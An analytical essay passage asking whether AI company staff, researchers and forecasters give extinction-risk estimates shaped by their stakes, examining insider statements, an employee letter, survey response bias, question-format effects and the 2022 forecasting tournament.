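Several people who run or have worked for AI companies have publicly given a numerical estimate of the risk. Axios reports figures from Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger, and Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* gives Musk's. The last two figures in the table come from video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, summarises the interviews.

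| Person | Connection to AI companies | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | Extinction | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | Runs SpaceX, which develops AI | AI destroys humanity | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | More than 10% |
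| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | Extinction | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | About 50% |

Even one person's estimate can be imprecise. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25%. Hubinger and Nanda gave only lower limits, so either could believe the figure is 12% or 40%.

Readers can also infer very little from the table about the views of these people's colleagues. Palisade acknowledges in its notes that its interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It has published 12 of its 22 interviews, and only one of the 12 people had worked at Anthropic. News reports have a similar bias, because they rarely cover an engineer who thinks the risk is 0.1%.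 One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

Some leaders avoid the subject. *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but the leaders of its parent company, Google, do not. The indicator is part of an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk. Both groups of leaders benefit when Google does well, so a stake in its profits alone doesn't explain the difference. The head of the Chinese company DeepSeek rarely speaks in public, and the government has told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so we can't infer his estimate from his silence.

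Sam Altman's public position has shifted as OpenAI has grown. In 2023 he urged American senators to introduce licences and outside audits for AI. By 2025 he had adopted a more optimistic tone and told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a later edition of the same assessment. The shift seems consistent with his views following his company's interests, but he was talking about regulation, and a person can come to oppose a rule without changing his estimate of the danger. The shift also wasn't permanent, since in September 2026 he agreed with Amodei's call to slow the pace of development, as SMARTmania reports.

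### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask for a way to slow AI development. A copy of the signatory list from 28 July has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). Fortune (2026) later put the total at more than 1,300.

This is far more people than any interview series has reached, and it shows that concern about the pace of AI extends well beyond a few dissidents. But we would need to know how many people at each company could have signed before concluding that Anthropic's staff are more than eight times as worried as Meta's. To illustrate with invented headcounts, Google's 191 signatories would be about 4% of a research division of 5,000 people, but closer to 0.1% of a workforce of 150,000. A real comparison would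 also have to choose between the division and the whole company, and in this example that choice changes the share by a factor of 30.

Roles matter for the same reason. If half of safety researchers signed and only 2% of other engineers did, a company with a large safety team would collect many more signatures than a rival of the same size with a small one, even if people in the same job held identical views at both companies.

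Even a full breakdown of the signatures by employer and role would not show how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose 533 people at a company of 4,000 sign, and they put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. If the other 3,467 put it at 2%, the company's average is about 4%. If they put it at 15% but did not sign because they dislike petitions, worry about their careers or never saw the letter, the average is about 16%, with the same number of signatures.

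*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone could reasonably want a slowdown at a risk of 2% or of 50%, or for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as job losses or cyberattacks.

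Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 signatories (267) withheld their names. They presumably expected being identified to harm them, so public statements may understate how many company staff are worried. Those who gave their names may have had less to fear, since the first names on the list include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and it takes less courage to sign after your boss has. A slowdown that applied to every company would also not put any one of them at a disadvantage, so signing is only weak evidence that someone has put safety ahead of their employer's profits.

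### People whose stakes changed

Comparing a person's estimates from before and after they changed jobs avoids many of these problems, but the well-known cases include hardly any estimates from before the change.

Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak freely, which implies that he was already worried while he worked there. He has since given an estimate of 10% to 20%, but without a private figure from his last years at the company, we cannot tell whether leaving also changed his mind.

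Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told her. But he still has shares in OpenAI, so he could profit from his own warnings if, as the advertising theory claims, warnings about extinction raise the value of AI companies. If they lower it, he could lose money on those shares as well as the Anthropic shares he gave up.

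Coxon gave Mills no probability, so his case can't show a change in his estimate. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is consistent with a chance of 1% or 50%. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He finally left because models were improving faster and becoming harder to monitor while the companies were under pressure to win. On this account, what he saw at work increased his concern, and that concern led him to give up the shares.

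Several others have left in a similar way. NDTV lists Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, a safety chief who left Anthropic in 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a deal with the Pentagon, a concern more about weapons than extinction. The list is a biased sample of people who leave AI companies, because those who think the danger is exaggerated are less likely to publish a resignation letter about it.

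Paul Christiano moved in the other direction. He once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and later advised the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm. That week, according to Ghaffary, he said "I now believe there is a meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

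Christiano's words "I now believe" suggest that his concern had grown when he joined the board, whereas we would expect him to sound calmer if a tie to a company made people play down the danger. This is one of the better pieces of evidence against the suspicion that people play down the danger to protect profits, but it has weaknesses. A board seat may affect his reputation more than his income. OpenAI may have chosen him because he was known to be worried, and he had reason to reassure other safety researchers that he had not changed sides. AI had also advanced a great deal in the preceding months, which could have alarmed him whether or not he took the job.

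### Do alarmed insiders clear the companies of playing down the risk?

In its simplest form, Yampolskiy's comparison with tobacco representatives is wrong about the leading AI companies in 2026. These companies employ scientists who have told the public that there is at least a 10% chance their product will kill everyone, whereas tobacco firms employed no such scientists.

However, most of the employees who say this work on safety. Hubinger leads a team whose purpose is to prevent the disaster he describes, and Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Their jobs and professional standing depend on the danger being real, much as they would at a safety charity. Their estimates are therefore weak evidence about whether owning shares in an AI company makes people complacent. The views of product engineers and sales staff would be more informative,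 since they own shares too but have no professional reason to worry.

Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, gives second-hand evidence about his colleagues. TechSpot reports his claim that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones. Senior staff usually have more equity, so we would expect them to express less concern if people played down the risk to protect their profits. Coxon also said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at risk for civilisation, whereas those at Anthropic understood it well but felt locked into a race. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he has heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private after choosing more sensible-sounding words for the press.

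If Coxon is right about the executives, their public statements are milder than their beliefs. That would contradict the advertising theory and partly support the profit-protection suspicion, because a stake can change what people say without changing what they believe. But executives may also soften their words to avoid sounding like cranks. Coxon is only one witness, and he was making a public case against the companies when he said this.

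A high estimate also doesn't rule out an incentive effect, because it may have been higher still without the stake. Suppose that a researcher would put the risk at 30% if she worked at a university, but her shares have led her to believe 10%. She would still sound alarmed to almost everyone outside the field. The summit attendees' median of 25% is higher than the lower limits that Hubinger and Nanda gave. An incentive effect would produce this difference, but we would expect it anyway because the attendees were considering a longer period and included disempowerment.

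The usual reply is that alarm can be good for business. Ghaffary notes that critics suspect technology leaders of seeking publicity, regulatory capture, and a reputation as the best people to control the technology. NDTV describes related reasoning within the companies, which holds that if someone is going to build a dangerous technology anyway, it seems better for the most responsible company to get there first. Someone who accepts this argument can treat a high estimate of the danger as a reason to work faster, so they can comfortably hold valuable shares while believing the danger is serious.

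This reply works for the bare percentages but is less convincing for some of the statements that came with them. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to find one. A company that wants investors and regulators to see it as the most responsible builder would be unlikely to advertise that, especially weeks before its shares go on sale. Christiano's comment about OpenAI was similarly awkward for the company whose board he was joining. Admissions like these are better evidence of sincerity than a figure of 10% or 25%, because it is much harder to see how the employer benefits from them. They are still the views of individuals, and they don't show how many colleagues agree.

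## Does it matter who runs the survey and who answers it?

People who run surveys about AI risk have stakes too. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism, paid for the 2023 ESPAI, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has also taken money from Effective Altruism Funds. A team with such donors could benefit from finding that AI researchers also fear extinction. Some of the survey's critics have professional reasons to want the opposite result.

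### The case against ESPAI

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

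Neither feature seems to have inflated the results. The question that assumed superhuman machines got lower average estimates than the questions that did not. The version that named a mechanism, a loss of human control, got the highest, so adding the detail van Erven wanted might have raised the estimates.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, conceal their uncertainty and disagreements, and leave no room for other ways of describing the risks. Grace and colleagues accept part of this, saying that their respondents are experts in AI research but not in forecasting, and that even the average answers may be unreliable because they change with the wording. AI Impacts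 replies that governments already base decisions on guesses about AI, and that Grace and colleagues' survey disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

Estimates can be inaccurate and still show whether they follow people's stakes, as long as they are off by the same amount for everyone being compared. A bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too heavy for everyone still shows which of two people weighs more.

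The London team also made choices that suited its outlook. It wants policymakers to spend less time on speculative risks and more on present ones. Its finding that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk depends on how it sorted their written answers. It put "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories, although some of those answers describe what ESPAI calls permanent disempowerment. A team with AI Impacts' outlook might have merged these three categories with existential risk and reported up to 10%.

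The respondents to the two surveys may disagree less than the headlines imply. In London's survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and most ESPAI respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The surveyors' outlooks seem to have influenced their questions and emphasis more than the researchers' answers.

### AI Impacts' safeguards

AI Impacts says it has little incentive to please its funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. But the money may be easy to find because funders expect to like the results. A donor who worries about extinction can pay a team that already wants to ask about it, without anyone distorting the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary and that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI extinction.

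The survey's design is a better defence. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick convenient results. They first offered one pilot group of about 1,000 people $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and offered another group nothing. The paid group was much more likely to respond, so they extended the offer to everyone. Payment attracts people who have no particular interest in the subject and would otherwise ignore the survey.

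The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022, AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and with none. Each combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment. The respondents could also differ despite similar response rates, because MIRI's logo might attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

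The team assigned versions of the questions at random, so respondents could not choose the version that suited their views. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end, so few left in protest partway through. But about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich seems to have done. Even if all of them had answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the share who gave at least 10% would have fallen only from 38% to about 32%.

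### What a 15% response rate could hide

A much larger group never opened the survey. Of the 18,459 people whose email addresses worked, 2,778 responded, or 15%. If researchers who gave at least 10% were *k* times as likely to respond as the others, their true share among everyone invited would be

0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.62 × *k*).

| How likely worried researchers were to respond, compared with others | True share who would give at least 10% |
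|---|---|
| Half as likely | 55% |
| Equally likely | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 17% |

Out of every 1,000 people invited, about 150 responded, of whom 57 gave an estimate of at least 10% and 93 gave a lower one. If people with estimates that high were twice as likely to respond as the rest, at rates of about 24% and 12%, the survey would get this result with only about 235 of them among the 1,000 invited.

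Worried researchers could therefore be rare only if they were much more likely than others to answer the survey. A smaller difference in response rates could overturn the finding that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share among researchers would be slightly under half, and the median would fall below 5%.

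AI Impacts has a good argument that the result did not come from enthusiasts choosing to respond. Researchers who had barely thought about the effects of superhuman machines had little reason to seek out the survey, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

This argument doesn't cover sceptics who stayed away because they disliked the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey why they had done so. Only 12 answered, and two mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as drawing attention away from current risks to long-term ones. AI Impacts suggests a better test would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents give different answers.

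The London survey is more exposed to this problem because it offered no payment and had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues put the rate at 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people in the final dataset.

A high response rate does not make a sample representative either. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares, of MIRI, co-wrote. About 129 of 180 attendees (72%) answered beforehand. Among the 89 people whose answers before and after the event could be matched, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. The speaker helped run the survey, and the respondents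 had chosen to hear him and had just listened to him try to persuade them, so we can infer almost nothing about anyone else from the result.

### Which researchers stayed away

To see who was missing from the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not.

| Group | Likelihood of responding, compared with the average invitee |
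|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% |
| Women | 66% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% |
| Based in Asia | 84% |

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and told Scientific American that people with less email to answer, who tend to be more junior, would be more likely to take part. The low figure for heavily cited researchers supports her guess. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Estimates varied little with seniority, so the shortage of senior researchers probably did not change the overall result much. Researchers educated in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so more responses from Asia would probably have raised the average.

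The shortage of company researchers makes the comparison between industry and academia less precise but doesn't automatically bias it. Bias arises if people's views influence response rates more in one sector than in the other. Suppose that 38% of academics and 25% of company researchers would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If academics' views don't affect whether they respond, but worried company researchers are twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, the survey results will show 38% in academia and 40% in industry. Company researchers would then look slightly more worried than academics, despite a real gap of 13 points in the other direction.

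The payment could have this effect because fifty dollars means less to a well-paid engineer than to a doctoral student, so the engineers who respond may do so mainly because the subject interests them. Fear of being identified by their employer might have the opposite effect, by keeping worried staff from responding. If 38% of both groups would give an estimate of at least 10%, but the company researchers who held that view were half as likely to respond as their colleagues, only 23% of company respondents would give such an estimate. The published response rates can't show whether either happened, because they don't include the views of people who didn't respond.

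### Lightning strikes and future presidents

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it changed how it asked for a probability. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates. Most came from the UK and the US, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. When it asked them for percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

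In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people from the same sample the odds of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate each risk by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

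Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, or nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The gaps between groups of people are tiny in comparison:

| Comparison | Median estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and company researchers, 2023 | 5% and 5% | 1 |
| Researchers with first degrees from Asia and North America, 2023 | 10% and 5% | 2 |
| Safety leaders in 2026 and AI researchers in 2023 | 25% and 5% | 5 |
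| Domain experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 3% and 0.38% | 8 |
| College graduates asked for percentages and for odds after examples | 2% and 0.000003% | 600,000 |

We can't tell from the experiment which of the graduates' answers is closer to the truth. It also changed two things at once. People asked for a percentage may favour whole numbers between 1 and 99, while people shown examples of very rare events may favour very long odds. To separate the two effects, the institute could show some people the same examples expressed as percentages and others a list of more common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

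AI Impacts knows of no other study that has found an effect this large, and doubts that the effect matters much for ESPAI. It argues that someone who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole percentage would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This holds only if people have a number in mind before they see the question. A person with only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely could write 5% on one form and one in a million on the other. AI Impacts' better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably come across other rare risks, did not give lower estimates than their colleagues, though these researchers also answered in percentages.

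The research group Rethink Priorities found a similar problem when it surveyed the American public. When it offered a choice of verbal answers, an estimated 66% of adults thought that extinction from AI was "not at all likely". *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that when the group later asked for a percentage, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but it is hard to believe that so many people moved from "not at all likely" to 15%.

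### When the format changes the gap between groups

A question format that changes everyone's estimates by the same factor can't create or reverse a link between stakes and estimates. Suppose safety researchers say 20% and company staff say 5%. A format that divides every answer by ten would give 2% and 0.5%. The safety researchers' estimate would still be four times that of company staff, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 1.5, and rounding to whole numbers could hide some of it.

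This reasoning fails when the groups answer different surveys, as they do in most comparisons between safety researchers and AI researchers in general. It also fails when the same question affects the groups differently. The examples and scale in a question will probably influence people who make up a figure on the spot but have little effect on people who have already settled on one. Safety researchers are more likely to have a settled figure, so showing everyone the odds of a lightning strike as an example could greatly widen the gap between them and other researchers.

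A difference of this kind could even reverse which of two groups looks more worried. Suppose company researchers have thought about extinction and settled on 3%, while academics have only a vague sense that it is unlikely. If a survey asks for percentages, the academics might say 5% and look more worried. If it first shows them the odds of rare events, they might say 1 in 100,000, and the company researchers' estimate, still 3%, would be 3,000 times higher.

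The sponsor's identity can affect some respondents more than others, for similar reasons. A respondent who knows the surveyor may adjust her answer to please him, as could have happened when Bensinger of MIRI surveyed his own field. A stranger to that community would have no reason to do so.

O'Donovan and colleagues found one difference between sectors that ESPAI's medians do not show. Researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that "members of the public worry too much about the risks of AI". People who wanted to protect their industry would say this, and questions about percentages may hide the difference. But the statement covers every kind of risk, so someone could agree with it because they think people worry too much about privacy or jobs, and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

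There is no direct evidence that ESPAI's sponsor or format distorted its comparison between industry and academia, but nobody has tested whether the format affects the two sectors' answers differently. AI Impacts could test this in its next survey by randomly asking half of each sector for percentages and the other half for odds after showing them a list of rare events. If estimates were lower in the odds format by the same factor in both sectors, the format would not explain why the sectors differ or agree. If the factors differed, the finding that company researchers and academics agree would apply only to questions that ask for percentages.

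## Why did experts and superforecasters disagree in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about catastrophic risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups answered the same questions, so the gap can't come from comparing different surveys. Neither group changed its estimates much during four months of discussion.

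The experts' stakes may not explain the gap. Nuclear experts' estimates of nuclear extinction exceeded the superforecasters' by almost the same factor as AI experts' estimates of AI extinction did. In a follow-up study, worried and sceptical forecasters also agreed much more about the next thousand years than about this century.

### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included 32 AI specialists, 15 people who studied long-run risks in general, and smaller groups who worked on biological, nuclear and climate risks. The institute recruited experts by contacting university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. It then chose the most qualified of several hundred applicants.

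Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The institute then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions.

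The institute offered money for arguments that persuaded other participants and for correct forecasts of lesser events, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute also paid participants for correctly guessing what others would answer.

### Prizes for questions nobody can collect on

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 3% chance will score 0.0009, and one who gave it 0.38% will score about 0.00001. Such a small difference would hardly motivate anyone, especially after a 78-year wait. If humanity dies out, no one will be alive to collect a prize, so a forecaster who cared only about the prize would always answer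 zero.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way around this. The organiser divides the forecasters into two independent groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes. Because nobody can see the other group's answers, the best strategy is to work out what careful forecasters would conclude, most obviously by studying the question carefully.

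The method has a weakness, which is that people can win by agreeing on an answer they haven't researched. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expects that anyone else who did it would reach the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

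In a randomised experiment by the same team, forecasters who used reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters rewarded for predicting real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group without such an incentive. The experiment had to use questions with known answers, so it is only indirect evidence that the method works for forecasts about 2100.

Reciprocal scoring also can't remove the influence of a stake. XPT participants gave their own forecasts and guessed other people's, but on the distant questions only the guesses could earn a prize within their lifetimes, so participants could exaggerate their own estimates for 2100 without penalty.

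### The size of the gap

The table compares the AI forecasts with those for nuclear war and for all causes combined, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it. In the AI and nuclear war rows, "experts" means specialists in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
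| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether AI will kill a large part of humanity at all. The experts put the probability of extinction at a quarter of the probability of catastrophe, and the superforecasters put it at a little under a fifth, so the two groups had fairly similar views on how likely a catastrophe would be to kill everyone.

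The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. For extinction, the gap is 2.6 points for AI and 0.5 for nuclear war, because both groups thought nuclear extinction much less likely than AI extinction. As ratios, the two gaps are almost the same size. Stakes in AI can't explain why nuclear specialists gave estimates seven times as high as the superforecasters'. The tournament had only 12 nuclear experts, though, so the true ratio could be well above or below seven.

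The two groups' forecasts were closer on risks with a historical record. According to Astral Codex Ten, the experts gave an 8% chance of a severe non-engineered plague, and the superforecasters 4%. They roughly agreed about how much the planet would warm. They disagreed most about events that have never happened, such as global nuclear war and an AI catastrophe. Without a record to limit the answers, people's stakes can influence them more, but so can their temperaments and their theories about how the world works.

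### Were the experts repeating their community's view?

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have a professional stake in the subject, since 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

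A difference of this size in movement membership could produce the whole gap in medians, even though most experts had never been to a meetup. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone who had attended one gave a higher estimate than everyone who hadn't, and that experts and superforecasters were otherwise identical. The experts' median would then be higher than 86% of non-attendees' estimates (50 ÷ 58), while the superforecasters' median would be higher than only 55% of them (50 ÷ 91). The medians would be 3% and 0.38% if 14% of non-attendees gave at least 3% and 45% gave at least 0.38%, which is quite possible. In reality, some attendees must have been less worried than some non-attendees, so the effect would be smaller.

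Comparing attendees with non-attendees within each group would show how much of the gap is associated with involvement in the movement, but not why. Attending a meetup brings no financial gain, but selection, new arguments and group influence could all produce a difference.

Two comparisons suggest that the movement's influence was limited. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is well known in effective altruism, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over about a century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. The tournament's experts gave a much lower probability for AI, 3%, and a higher one for nuclear war, 0.55%. Ord's broader definition, which includes disasters that some people survive, explains part of the AI difference. It also makes the nuclear difference more striking, because the experts gave a higher probability to a narrower outcome.

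The AI experts' 3% is also no higher than the median among AI researchers in general, who gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 2023 ESPAI. Few of those researchers are likely to be effective altruists. The ESPAI question covered more outcomes than the tournament's and had no deadline, so the two groups may well have held similar views. If so, the superforecasters' estimates are the ones that need explaining.

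Another possibility is that specialists exaggerate the danger they study because it makes their work seem important. If so, AI specialists should have given the highest estimates of extinction risk from AI. Astral Codex Ten gives the tournament's range as roughly 0.3% to 5%, so another group of experts was presumably more worried than the AI specialists. That group may have been the people who study long-run risks in general, who also have a professional interest in the subject.

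### Who joined and who dropped out

In the tournament, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 39 experts and 72 superforecasters finished. If the experts who left were less worried than those who stayed, the final answers would overstate how worried the experts were as a group.

One commenter on the institute's announcement thought the drop-out rates pointed to a deeper difference between the two groups. Superforecasters are used to spending months of their spare time on tournaments, but this is unusual for academics. The experts who agreed to take part may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter suggested giving participants a personality test and recruiting a third group, such as academics who don't study existential risk. This explanation also fits the nuclear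 results, since joining was just as unusual a choice for the nuclear experts.

That explanation is harder to reconcile with ESPAI, a short, paid survey that produced a similar median. ESPAI had its own selection problems, but it did not select for people willing to debate strangers for months.

### People who expect every kind of disaster

Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk too. Someone whose income depends on AI safety gains nothing by exaggerating the danger of nuclear war, and might lose funding to the people who work on it, so a stake in AI alone would not produce this pattern. But some organisations and donors work on all three dangers, so a stake in existential risk as a field could produce it.

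A simpler explanation is temperament, since some people may expect the world to cope with most threats and others may expect it to fail. How people use numbers could also matter, because someone who writes "1%" for anything unlikely will look more worried about every risk than someone who writes "0.01%". The wording experiment that moved college graduates' estimates by a factor of 600,000 shows that such numbers can be a poor guide to beliefs. An employee of the institute, in a personal comment, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are more practised with probabilities. The nuclear experts, at least, were willing to use fractions of a percent, as their median was 0.55%.

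Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. If this skill goes with good judgment, the result supports the superforecasters' lower estimates. But the pattern could also arise because people assume that others think as they do. Someone who put AI extinction at 1% and guessed that everyone agreed would predict both groups' medians much more accurately than someone who did the same at 30%.

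The institute also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. Most superforecasters had no career in AI safety to protect, so their choice suggests that the two groups disagreed less about priorities than their probability estimates might imply.

### Did the worried participants see what they wanted to see?

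In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that motivated reasoning explains why participants did not change their minds. They argue that four months without movement would be puzzling if people had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when there is little risk of an embarrassing correction. That risk is lower for forecasts about 2100 than for forecasts about 2024, because forecasters who are wrong about 2100 will never find out.

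The participants most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run.

A sincere belief that the danger will arrive late would produce the same contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to overtake humanity around 2045 and another around 2450. Both will expect very little to go wrong by 2030, but they will disagree sharply about 2100. The worried forecaster's theory would lead her to give moderate short-range answers even if she had no fear of embarrassment.

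Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about global warming, even though nobody will soon be able to check a climate forecast for 2100 either. This also counts against the idea that distant deadlines are enough to make people extreme. Both groups had detailed climate models to work from and nothing comparable for AI, so a lack of evidence may matter more than a lack of feedback.

The worried participants' overestimate of other people's concern is more informative, though it doesn't clearly favour motivated reasoning. Participants who deliberately exaggerated the risk to draw attention to AI would have inflated their own estimates but tried to guess other people's accurately, because those guesses could win money. But the worried participants guessed too high, so they seem to have believed that informed people would share their alarm, perhaps because most of the people they discussed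 it with did. That suggests group influence or self-deception more than deliberate exaggeration.

The journal paper's mechanism could also affect superforecasters. Someone who is proud of resisting dramatic predictions can dismiss a dramatic prediction about 2100 without any risk of correction. To distinguish motivated reasoning from honest belief, we would need to know whether people treat evidence differently when it threatens their view. Researchers could test this by asking people to judge a study's quality before and after they learn its conclusion.

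### Bad arguments or a bad format?

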